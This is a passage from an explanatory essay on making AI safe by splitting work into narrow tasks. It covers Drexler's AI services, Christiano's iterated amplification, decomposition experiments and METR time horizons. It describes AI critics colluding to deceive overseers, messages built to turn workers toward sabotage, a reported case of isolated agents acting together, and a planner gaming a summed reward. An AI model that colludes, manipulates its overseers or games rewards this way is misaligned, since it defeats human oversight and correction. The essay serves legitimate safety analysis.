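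The adapt branch has a different weakness. A service for building new services responds to requests, and nobody requests a detector for an attack nobody has thought of. Competitions between attackers and defenders would produce some of these requests, but someone would still have to decide which simulated attacks deserve money and attention.

A proposal on an AI safety forum applies a similar division to fighting rogue AI. It describes a bureaucracy of superintelligent but short-sighted systems, each with a narrow job such as examining a few frames of sensor data, improving a production line for screws or supervising a drone factory. One system, for example, assembles aircraft one at a time and loses all memory of each when it finishes. Some of these assemblies are simulated so that engineers can look for faults they couldn't measure on a real aircraft. Other AI systems check the work, people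 review the evidence, and simple hardware filters block messages from the rogue AI. The proposal calls this arrangement inherently aligned because no system has enough context to betray anyone.

A software engineer who had led a team at Google replied that even a few dozen well-defined components are hard to combine. He thought an attack on a data centre might be divisible into narrow tasks if nobody fought back, but that hunting intelligent opponents required far more flexibility. A rigid bureaucracy might have predictable weaknesses that a rogue AI could exploit, and its builders might discover them only when it failed. He also doubted that monitoring would stay practical. If a dangerous AI needs 1,000 chips or more, inspectors can probably keep track of the places that have them, but if it needs only ten, almost any room could hide it.

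The proposal's author agreed that thousands of engineers would have to design the assembly work and that the plan ultimately relied on human agency. This concession matters more than the claim that the system is inherently aligned. Resetting the aircraft builder keeps it from pursuing a plan across many aircraft, but someone still has to decide how many aircraft to build and where to send them.

### Whether the services would turn into an agent

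The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that tool AIs, which only give information or advice, will tend to be replaced by agents that act for themselves. He reasoned that a person who has to approve every step slows a system down, so companies that remove the person will win in fields such as high-speed trading. He also argued that agents learn better, because deciding what data to study, which experiment to run and how to use computing time are actions, and a system that chooses them well will outperform one that waits for instructions.

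Drexler accepts the commercial argument for tactics, such as launching a defensive missile, but not for strategy. United States nuclear strategy, for example, provides for an immediate response to an attack, but planners revised it over decades. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader can pick one when time is short. This argument is convincing when a few understandable options remain open for days. If a leader has only ten seconds to choose, the system that proposed the options has made most of the decision. An AI that copies itself across several countries in minutes could force leaders to make strategic choices that quickly.

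The argument about learning is weaker against CAIS, which already includes systems that choose their own data and experiments within a budget. Drexler does not object to agents with stable, bounded tasks, and he says that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents. This makes the model flexible, but it also means somebody has to keep the bounds in place. He gives the example of an AI with internet access and the goal of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. Its owner could describe it as an investment service, but it might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid.

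Commenting on CAIS in 2019, Ngo doubted that a collection of services would keep up with a single general agent. One reason to share his doubt is that knowledge from one part of a broad job often helps with another. For example, an investigator who has met the owner of a suspect data centre will read its logs differently, and a written summary of the meeting conveys only some of what she noticed. Drexler's answer is that a general agent must perform the same functions internally, and that combining them in one system makes them harder to test without simplifying the work. He also expected a general agent to require conceptual breakthroughs that services do not need.

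Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that language models had weakened this answer. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single model could translate, write software and answer medical questions. He said this significantly, though not decisively, undercut his argument about how hard general systems are to build, and that general agents looked easier to reach than he had thought. He added that a model without goals can easily play an AI that has them, even one that plans to conquer the world. But he still saw no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable or safer. In his view, developers could give one general model many focused roles through further training and instructions. He expected the main threat to come from people who used AI irresponsibly or maliciously.

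Building services on general language models removes one layer of protection from the tree. In 2019, a program that reads logs might have contained little knowledge of anything else. Drexler described a way to strip out unnecessary knowledge by making AI systems compete to produce the shortest program that could still learn a wide range of tasks. Such a program would have no room for geography, history or facts about people. A log reader built on a general language model contains all of these, along with knowledge of software vulnerabilities.

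The most fundamental objection is that coordinating a thousand services for five years itself requires an agent. Drexler replies that coordination also consists of bounded tasks, such as selecting a service, allocating resources to it and checking its quality. A system made of such tasks may still tend to protect itself and acquire resources, as the world economy does, but he thinks it would be misleading to say that it has a will.

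That reply shows that coordination need not be the job of one AI. The comparison with the economy is less reassuring, because an economy can develop in ways that few people want and nobody can easily stop. Drexler warns that linked services might develop unintended, agent-like behaviour, and he calls for more study of when this happens. In the five-year task, it could happen through a series of sensible changes that save labour. The analysts might let an AI rank the signals, then choose which sensors to move, and later order new detectors. Together, these changes would transfer most of the integration work from people to the AI.

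### Collusion and shared failure

CAIS relies on AI systems to criticise each other's work, so it fails if they cooperate to deceive people. Drexler thinks designers can prevent this. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly, can see each other's actions and can succeed without everyone's help. Designers can reverse these conditions by using many systems with different training and opposing objectives, erasing their memories between jobs and giving each one only the information it needs. If any one critic can expose a deception, it works only if all of them take part.

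This safeguard can also stop good plans. If any one of five critics can stop a plan, and each independently objects to 5 per cent of good plans by mistake, together they will stop about 23 per cent of good plans. Somebody will have to overrule some of the objections, and a deceptive plan can get through if that person overrules the only critic that correctly objected to it.

Separation can also fail in practice. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had acted together in July. A design that depends on isolation therefore needs regular tests of whether it holds.

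Systems can also fail together without cooperating. Suppose each of five critics misses 10 per cent of bad plans. If their errors are independent, all five will miss the same bad plan only once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵). But if the critics are copies of one model, they may share a blind spot. If 2 per cent of bad plans fall into it, all five will miss at least 2 per cent, which is at least 2,000 times as many as with independent errors. Adding more copies would not lower that minimum. An intelligent attacker will look for the blind spot, so most of the bad plans the critics face may fall into it.

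In 2023, Drexler pointed out that developers can make language models more diverse through training and instructions. Instructions alone are the weakest method, because two copies with different roles still have the same underlying network. Using models from different companies is probably better, although their training data overlap. The most independent check may be something other than a language model, such as a meter on a power cable, a mathematical proof or an inspector who visits the building. Engineers can measure how independent the checks are by planting faults and counting how often the checks miss the same ones, but the count covers only the kinds of fault they thought of.

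A group of AI services can fail even without deception or shared blind spots. Lewis Hammond and colleagues, in a 2025 report on the risks of interacting AI agents, distinguish collusion from *miscoordination*, in which agents with compatible aims get in each other's way, and from *conflict*, in which their aims differ. In the five-year task, two services might each do their job correctly and still get in each other's way, if one shut down a server to contain a suspect AI just as the other was copying it for evidence.

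Nenad Tomašev and colleagues argued in December 2025 that general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They recommend controlling how agents interact, as well as the agents themselves, by confining them to managed markets with audit records, reputations and human oversight. For the five-year task, this would mean recording which service supplied each claim, so that investigators could trace a bad decision to its source. These records would also make it easier to notice if a single ranking service had begun to influence every branch.

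The coordinators remain the hardest part to secure. Drexler's precautions against collusion suit an AI that reads logs, because its memory can be erased every day and it needs to know about only one data centre. Coordinators have to remember past incidents and see the wider situation to connect signals from around the world. If an AI does this work, it needs memory and broad information that the other systems in the tree can do without.

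## Splitting one hard question among many workers

Drexler's scheme leaves the coordinators with broad questions of judgement, which are hard to confine to one data centre or one night. Paul Christiano, the critic of pivotal acts, proposed splitting up such questions too, using a method he calls *iterated amplification*. Many workers each answer a small part of a question, and a model learns to reproduce the group's answer.

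Developers can train a model to answer well only if somebody can demonstrate a good answer or at least recognise one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out that some tasks, such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, are too large for anyone to demonstrate or judge. Waiting for the results can take years, and training on an easier measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, may reward manipulation. Amplification tries to solve this problem by combining smaller judgements that a person can make.

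### How amplification works

The method repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. A person receives a question, thinks of a subquestion that would help, and passes it to a copy of the model.
2. After reading the reply, the person asks another subquestion. When a fixed number of replies are in, the person writes an answer to the original question.
3. Developers train the model to give that answer directly, without the subquestions.
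4. The person goes back to work with copies of the improved model.

At first the model answers at random, so it doesn't help the person and learns only what one person can answer alone. Its answers to those simple questions then help the person with slightly harder ones, and the model learns these too. The person working with several copies of the model can answer slightly harder questions than a single copy can, which gives the model something to learn from. To save human time, developers can train a second model to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines the replies.

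*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for the answers of a person who has access to a model M. Each cycle trains the next model to imitate the amplified version of the last one:

M₍ₙ₊₁₎ ≈ Amp(Mₙ).

If the person asks five subquestions each time, the first useful model stands in for one person, the next for six, and the one after that for 31. After ten cycles, the model stands in for about 2.4 million people, although no cycle needs more than one person and five copies of the model per question.

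In 2016 Christiano described the ideal that this process approaches. A person can consult a machine that answers every question exactly as that person would if they could consult the same machine. He calls this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", because the person in effect consults a copy of themselves, who consults another copy, and so on. HCH is useful as a standard because if even a perfect version gave harmful answers, imitating it well would not make a model safe.

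A real model also doesn't have to follow the steps in the tree. Christiano and colleagues expect training to discard the decomposition, leaving a model that may use shortcuts and process the problem as a whole. This makes the model faster, but nobody can then check its answer by reading the subquestions behind it.

### A question from the protective task

Suppose investigators suspect that a data centre abroad is running an unaligned AI. The question could pass through two levels of the tree like this:

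- **Should we cut off the data centre tonight or watch it for another week?**
  - How likely is it that an unaligned AI is running there?
    - Does the centre's power use match the work it has declared?
    - Is there a harmless explanation for last night's file transfer?
  - What could go wrong if we wait?
    - Which outside systems can the AI already reach?
    - How long would it take to copy itself elsewhere?
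  - What would cutting it off cost?
    - Which hospitals and companies depend on the centre?
    - Would it alert copies of the AI that are already running elsewhere?

Each question on the lowest level is a narrow task, or close to one, but the answers depend on one another. The worker who estimates the risk of waiting may assume that the AI does not know anyone is watching. The worker who checks the power use then asks the centre's operator for its bills, and the AI reads the operator's email. Both workers do their jobs well, but the estimate is now wrong, and only somebody who sees both pieces of work can tell.

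The person at the top also has to decide how much disruption to hospitals is acceptable for a given reduction in risk. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar case, comparing two designs for a city's transit system, and note that combining the answers takes value judgements. They hope the model will learn these from the person along with the facts. They add that a very sophisticated model might also take over choosing the subquestions, and would then be doing much of the integration work.

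### Whether good intent survives

The argument for safety is inductive and starts with a worker who is trying to help, which for Christiano means being honest, volunteering useful information and accepting correction. If a group of such workers is also trying to help, and if training passes this intent on to the next model, then every later model will have it. The group is always somewhat more capable than the model it trains, so the supervisor should never fall far behind. William Saunders, a researcher who studied the proposal in 2018, stressed that it aims for an AI that tries to do what its overseer wants, and that such an AI could still make a catastrophic mistake.

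In 2018, Yudkowsky challenged the induction, observing that the argument needs another premise because aligned parts need not add up to an aligned whole. To show why, he reversed a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which someone who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules for handling symbols. In Yudkowsky's version, kind people carry out the steps of an enormous computation that none of them understands. Their kindness has no effect on the result because they cannot tell whether the computation serves good or evil.

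His test case was a team of workers who each live for one day. They start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that depends on calculus. If they could manage it only by running a program they did not understand, we could not infer anything about what the program was doing from their good intentions.

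Christiano accepted that aligned parts are not enough, but argued that misalignment comes from certain kinds of optimisation (searching for whatever scores highest on some measure). He therefore wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. He thought the dispute was about how far thinking can be split into parts, and suggested settling it with experiments on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

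Christiano also conceded that well-meaning workers can set up a harmful search by accident. Suppose one worker answers "What does the user want?" and another answers "Which action is best by that standard?" Each question is harmless alone, but together they produce a search for the action that best fits a possibly wrong description of the user's wishes. In the protective task, one worker might define success as detecting few unaligned AIs, and another might find that the surest way to do this is to close the detection offices. A person who read both answers would notice the problem, but might miss a subtler version. He concluded that whoever divides the work has to know which combinations are dangerous, and he regarded this as an open theoretical problem.

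Yudkowsky also doubted the training step. A perfect copy of a good person would be good, but he thought an AI able to make such a copy would already be dangerously powerful. A rough copy might have extra properties that no test reveals. For example, it is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as sending phone signals by switching the computer's memory on and off. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic. He planned to have the amplified group, which is more capable than the new model, examine how the model works inside. Such checks take computing time. Yudkowsky could accept a system about 20 times slower than its rivals, while Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown almost hopeless.

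After GPT-3 and similar models appeared, Christiano told Soares that they had made Yudkowsky's position on imitation look much worse, because they imitated people imperfectly yet did useful work and broadly shared human common sense about what one ought to do. He expected these qualities to last when many copies worked together, though he said this was not yet clear. Soares still doubted that a group of harmless reasoners could have a real insight into a hard mathematical problem without the group as a whole becoming dangerous, and he had seen little evidence either way. Good imitation of one person does not settle that question, because Yudkowsky already assumed that his clerks were good people.

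### How much each worker should see

Workers can also turn against the group. Comparing their answers gives good protection when only an occasional worker does this by chance. But it gives none against what Christiano calls an *attack*, a message that makes a worker stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotage. Copies share weaknesses, so the same message can work on all of them. Drexler's AI critics might share weaknesses too.

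His remedy is to make every question too simple to contain an attack. Saunders pointed out that the resulting system is very different from the one most readers imagine. With a *wide view* (which he calls high-bandwidth oversight), a worker has between 15 minutes and a day and can read as much of the material as time allows. With a *narrow view* (low-bandwidth oversight), the worker can read only messages from a fixed list and passes everything else along unread. Christiano guessed that a list of 10⁸ messages would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ would not. A vocabulary of 10,000 words already allows 10⁸ two-word messages.

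A list that short can be tested. Christiano calculated that ten people, each trying a new message every 30 seconds, could test about 2 million in a year. He suspected that a deliberate search would find attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so a year of searching might be as informative as 100 million random messages.

He also sketched a proof that splitting a question makes it simpler. Imagine asking someone to make up questions at random, and let μ(Q) be the probability that they come up with Q. The *complexity* of Q is

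k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

so contrived questions, which presumably include attacks, have high complexity. Half the time, the person makes up a question by first thinking of a larger one and then picking one of its N subquestions. If a subquestion Q′ could come from any of the larger questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, then

μ(Q′) ≥ (1/2N) × (μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …).

It follows that Q′ is no more complex than the question it actually came from, as long as that question contributes at most 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets. Someone who sees only the subquestion must therefore have little chance of guessing its purpose, at most 1 in 32 if there are 16 subquestions. Christiano was sure that complexity could be defined better, but his condition shows the trade-off in making workers secure. Each worker is safe from attack because the question no longer reveals its purpose.

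That also makes a narrow worker's output easy to misuse. A worker who is asked how long a data centre's backup batteries last cannot tell whether the answer will help to contain an AI or to black out a hospital. Seeing the whole file would make the purpose clear, but the file includes the suspect AI's messages to its owner, which the AI may have written to win over anyone who reads them.

Narrow views lower the quality of the work, too. A translator who never sees a whole sentence will translate it badly, and if the work is split finely enough, no worker knows French and the group has to rely on a dictionary. Christiano accepted this loss and hoped that the group could learn to use outside experts. Saunders concluded that an AI trained this way would no longer learn to reason from people, because people would first have to work out explicit methods of reasoning for it to learn. This made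 him more nervous about the proposal, but he thought the version with a wide view might still serve as a fallback for limited tasks over a limited time. The five-year task has a time limit, but its scope is broad.

A group of workers may be vulnerable to attack even if each worker is immune. Hackers can take over a program without adding any code, by making it run fragments of its own code in a new order. One critic of amplification argued that a group flexible enough to answer general questions is probably vulnerable to the same kind of attack. The right input could make the group carry out an attacker's program while every worker handled only harmless messages. The critic added, following a suggestion from Saunders, that the group might also find the attack harder to notice because each worker sees only a small part of the task.

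### Three trials

Christiano and colleagues tested the training cycle in 2018 on five kinds of puzzle that a computer can check. A hand-written algorithm took the person's place in splitting the questions. One puzzle amounts to following a card through repeated identical shuffles of a 64-card pack. The algorithm splits the question of where the card is after 32 shuffles into two smaller ones, first where it is after 16, and then where a card starting from that position would be after another 16. Another puzzle is to find the shortest route between two points in a network.

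The models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the puzzle, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. So learning to split a problem can take far fewer examples than learning to solve it, provided a good way of splitting exists. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks. The puzzles also avoid the problem of context, because the meaning of "where is this card after 16 shuffles?" doesn't depend on who is asking or why.

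Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied the same problem with people. It first tested whether a group could produce an answer when each member saw only a small piece of the problem. It later switched to having groups judge answers written by someone else. In an experiment it reported in 2020, participants assessed short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. The groups caught some false claims because a step in the argument looked implausible. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method fragile even for arguments of only a few steps.

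OpenAI tried decomposition on a much larger task in a project that Christiano helped to manage. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise entire novels, although the model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. For context, it also received earlier summaries from the same level. People who had not read the book could judge each step, because they only had to compare a summary with the text it was based on. Without the split, each training example would have cost more than 50 times as much to collect.

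For the final test, the researchers used the 40 most popular books of 2020, all new to the model. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15 per cent scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received the same scores but were significantly better on average. The model's summaries of whole books also scored lower than its work on any of the separate steps, because errors from each level carried over to the next.

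Some mistakes came from splitting the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A longer passage would have prevented that error. Wu and colleagues describe a harder case, in which love or resentment builds up through small details spread across a book. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary to include, so the final summary can miss one of the book's main themes.

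In the protective task, the weak signals that analysts need to connect could drop out of the daily reports in the same way. AI models can now read a whole novel in one pass, so they no longer need a tree to summarise a book, but they would still need one for five years of records from hundreds of data centres.

More encouragingly, models in the book trial that trained only on the opening part of each book (10 to 13 passages and the summary that combined them) did about as well on whole books as models trained at every level. This may be partly because training at the higher levels went badly, since the last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Still, skill at small pieces carried over to whole books. The trial tested only skill, since nobody in it was trying to deceive the readers.

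### When a stronger AI does the splitting

In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) ask whether alignment carries over in the same way. Their *part-to-complete generalisation* hypothesis is that if an AI's solutions to subtasks are aligned with human values, its complete solution will be too. This is close to the extra premise that Yudkowsky said was missing, but researchers can test it.

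Their design also changes who does what. A very capable AI, the planner, splits a hard task into subtasks. A human-level AI solves each subtask and judges the result, and people retrain this AI regularly as their values change. The planner then combines the results, and a separate program checks whether the complete answer is correct. If *R* is the score for correctness and *rᵢ* is the judge's score for subtask *i*, the planner's reward is

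*R* + *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *rₙ*.

Mai and colleagues illustrate the danger with an AI that has to book a restaurant for a group. The subtasks are to ask each person for their preferences, find a restaurant that suits everyone and reserve a table. Done in that order, they lead to one reservation. But a planner could instead reserve a table at every restaurant anybody mentions and then look for one that suits everyone. It would perform each subtask properly and still leave unwanted bookings. The equivalent in the protective task would be to suspend every suspect account and only then work out which suspensions the evidence supported.

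The restaurant example weakens their argument that a planner would find it hard to cheat when combining results because every piece has to satisfy the human-level judge, since every piece in the example does satisfy the judge. The reward formula also gives the planner an incentive to split jobs into too many pieces. If each subtask can earn up to one point, a planner can collect 20 points from the judge by splitting a job into 20 trivial pieces, but only five by splitting it into five sensible ones. Averaging the scores instead of adding them would remove that incentive.

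They suggest several ways to make the hypothesis more likely to hold. Developers could restrict how the planner combines results, for instance by forbidding one loop inside another, which would have prevented the extra bookings. They could show the judge a summary of the complete plan. They could also keep the subtasks about as hard as a human-level AI can handle, because smaller pieces shift more of the complexity into combining them. That advice contradicts Christiano's remedy for attacks, which is to make the pieces as simple as possible.

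Mai and colleagues report no experiment. They propose measuring the effect on risky tasks that normally need an expert, with a non-expert giving feedback on the pieces. Experts could then judge the complete solutions and count how often acceptable pieces add up to an unacceptable whole. This would work for a task that experts can assess within days, but not for a five-year plan. The planner, which is the most capable AI in the system, would also do most of the integration.

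## A million-step task done one step at a time

The trials of amplification used short puzzles and single books. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split one task into more than a million pieces, gave each piece to a small language model as a separate request, and finished without a mistake. Their result is strong evidence that a very long task can consist entirely of narrow ones, although the task they chose is unusually easy to split.

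### The puzzle and the method

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. When leading models of 2025 had to write out the whole solution themselves, they usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves) and failed almost every time with more.

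Meyerson and colleagues asked the model for one move at a time. Each request contained the rules, the previous move, the position of every disk and a fixed strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it where it was. The model returned its move and the new position, and a program copied these into the next request. No request included any earlier history, so the model did not have to keep track of it.

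For every step, the program collected at least three answers and accepted the first to lead every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because both are signs of faulty reasoning. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for shorter ones. In one of the long answers, the model treated a disk as free to move although another lay on top of it. It therefore counted three legal moves where the strategy allows only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit.

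Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often different models got a single step wrong. From this they calculated the lead in votes that each model would need for a 95 per cent chance of a perfect run, and the likely cost:

| Model | Wrong answers per step | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
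| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 36% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 12 | $71,200 |

The researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, because the service that ran the cheaper gpt-oss-20B was less reliable. The o3-mini model, which reasons at length before it answers, made slightly fewer errors but would have cost almost three times as much.

### Why voting works

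Even a small error rate makes a long task likely to fail. A model that gets 99.9 per cent of its steps right will get 1,000 in a row right only about 37 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). At gpt-4.1-mini's error rate, a million-step run without voting would contain about 2,300 mistakes.

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, and that voting stops when one answer leads by *k* votes. For every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead, there is a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer ahead. The first is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as the second, so the vote picks the right answer with probability

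1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of a perfect run. With *p* = 0.99 and 1,048,575 steps, the chance is about 34 per cent at *k* = 3 and about 99 per cent at *k* = 4. Each extra vote of lead makes an error on any one step about 99 times rarer, so a task a thousand times longer would need a lead of only 6 for a 95 per cent chance of success.

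Voting is cheap only because the pieces are small. If each request covered 1,000 moves, a model with *p* = 0.99 would get a batch right about once in 23,000 tries, and the program would need several right answers to the same batch. According to the paper's formula, the full run would cost about 17,000 times as much as it does with one move per request.

All of this assumes that errors are independent, but they were not entirely so. In an early test on 10,000 steps, no step went wrong in both of two runs. This was weak evidence of independence, because at that error rate even independent errors would coincide in only about one test in 20. In the full run, Meyerson and colleagues expected the first two votes to both be wrong on at most one or two steps, but without the strict filter for suspect answers they found far more such steps.

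Step 10,241 needed the most votes, 18. In two of the published sample answers for that step, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, mistook the bottom disk for the top one and chose the same illegal move. The two answers recorded the new position differently, so they were counted as different answers and their votes were not combined. If a model is wrong more than half the time on some step, and always in the same way, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. At an error rate of 60 per cent, the wrong answer wins 77 per cent of the time if the winner must lead by 3 votes and 98 per cent if it must lead by 10.

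### What the puzzle leaves out

The strategy was known in advance. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program could have solved the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether models can follow clear instructions without error, separately from whether they can think of a good plan. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, likewise describes it in its announcement *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) as "flawless execution of a known plan" and names planning as the next step.

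They did try a small version of that step, using some requests to split a problem in two, others to solve the parts, and others to vote on how to split and combine them. With enough votes, the system always multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly, and it was right 95 per cent of the time with six-digit numbers. But schoolchildren learn a way to split multiplication, so this is little evidence about problems that nobody knows how to split.

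Every step also had one right answer, which let the researchers measure error rates beforehand and let the program count votes by exact match. In the five-year task, reading one night's logs nearly meets this condition. Two hundred data centres would generate 365,000 such jobs in five years, which is within the range of the experiment. The puzzle is stricter in one respect, because a single wrong move spoils the run, while a transfer missed on Monday might still show up on Tuesday. Deciding whether to suspend a suspect account does not meet the condition. Ten copies of a model may all recommend suspension, but their agreement shows only what that model tends to recommend.

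The solver also had no adversary. The disks stayed where the last move had put them, and step 10,241, a weak point for the model, came up only once in a million moves. An unaligned AI would look for such weak points, including blind spots shared by Drexler's AI critics.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that splitting work this finely would make AI safer, because the model doing each step has little information and little effect, people can audit every step, and small models are enough. A model given only the positions of 20 disks does have little information it could use to plot. But the experiment measured accuracy rather than safety, and every request included the strategy that directed the million moves. In the protective task, writing and revising the strategy is integration work.

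### Long tasks done in one piece

An organisation could also give the whole task to one agent, and agents are getting better at long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the usual measure, the *time horizon*. METR, the evaluation organisation, times skilled people on a set of tasks, has an AI agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate. Human time is used here as a measure of a task's difficulty, and the agent usually works several times faster than a person.

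METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is not a 1,000-hour task, because many people could divide them up. By that standard, the Hanoi run is hardly a long task. A person making one move a second would need 291 hours, but the strategy determines the position before every move, so different people could do different stretches at the same time. METR's typical long task, debugging a complicated system, is much closer to integration work, because each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

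In early 2025, the best models had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, though METR's margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had already acknowledged in January that its test set had relatively few tasks the newest models could not do.

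METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

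These figures leave out some of the same things as the puzzle. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones: a computer can score all of METR's tasks, none involves competing or cooperating with other agents, and mistakes carry a penalty in only a few. Progress on ordinary work may be slower. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that from June to October 2026, OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon on its own internal work grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

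### Whether fresh starts help

A system that fails half the time is of little use for protection, so the horizon at higher success rates matters more. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate it in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of human-equivalent work, its success rate halves each time the task grows by *h*, the 50 per cent horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is then *h* × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32*h*.

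The first published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at a 50 per cent success rate and 63 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of 0.07. METR (2026) then fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered recent 50 per cent horizons by up to a fifth. With the corrected 12 hours and the same 63 minutes, the ratio would be about 0.09. From 12 hours at 50 per cent, Ord's model predicts nearly four hours at 80 per cent, but the measured figure is about one.

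Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fits a more flexible curve, in which the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

2^(−(*t*/*h*)^κ).

The risk of failure is constant if κ is 1, falls during the task if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ for AI agents cluster around 0.6, which gives a ratio of 0.15. That ratio is closer to the measured value for Opus 4.6 but still too high.

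Whether the risk of failure rises or falls as an agent works matters for decomposition, because each new piece starts the agent over. An agent with an eight-hour horizon completes an eight-hour task half the time. Suppose the task is split into eight one-hour pieces, with perfect handovers but no checking in between. If the risk is constant, the chance of success stays at 50 per cent. If the risk falls over time, with κ at 0.6, the chance drops to about 20 per cent, because the agent repeats the risky early stage eight times. If the risk rises, with κ at 1.5, the chance increases to about 78 per cent.

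Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that we can't tell from METR's curve which of these is true. If some tasks suit an agent better than others, and its risk of failure is constant within each task, its longest successful attempts will mostly come from the tasks that suit it. The average risk will then seem to fall as attempts get longer, even though it doesn't fall within any task. METR's data contain such differences between tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

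Zhao compares how often one attempt succeeds with how often two attempts at the same task both succeed. For five leading models in METR's older data, the comparison is evidence against a constant or falling risk, and so would favour fresh starts. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The method also relies on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, and Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths.

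The calculation changes if someone can recognise every failed piece and allow up to three independent attempts at each. With κ at 0.6, all eight pieces then succeed about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for three attempts at the whole task. However, GPT-5's results suggest that repeated attempts are often far from independent.

### The incentive to split

As agents become able to handle longer tasks, companies have less commercial reason to split those tasks up. A company that can give one agent a week's work doesn't have to design the pieces and pass results between them. Ngo's agent, which loses track of its task after a week or a month, would have been limited by its own abilities. Developers may now have to impose such a limit themselves and accept the drawbacks.

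However, an agent with a 12-hour horizon could do only about 10 minutes of work at 99 per cent reliability if its risk of failure were constant, and about 37 seconds if κ were 0.6. Ord warns that these estimates are deeply uncertain, because METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99 per cent horizon about 20 times as long as Hamilton's. Even so, anyone who needs very few errors has a practical reason to keep the pieces short and check each one.

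That reason applies only to work that somebody can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Deciding what to test next is part of the integration work in the five-year task. People may keep such decisions for now simply because AI makes them badly, but that protection will disappear if AI's judgement improves.

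## Debate, and arguments whose flaw no single step shows

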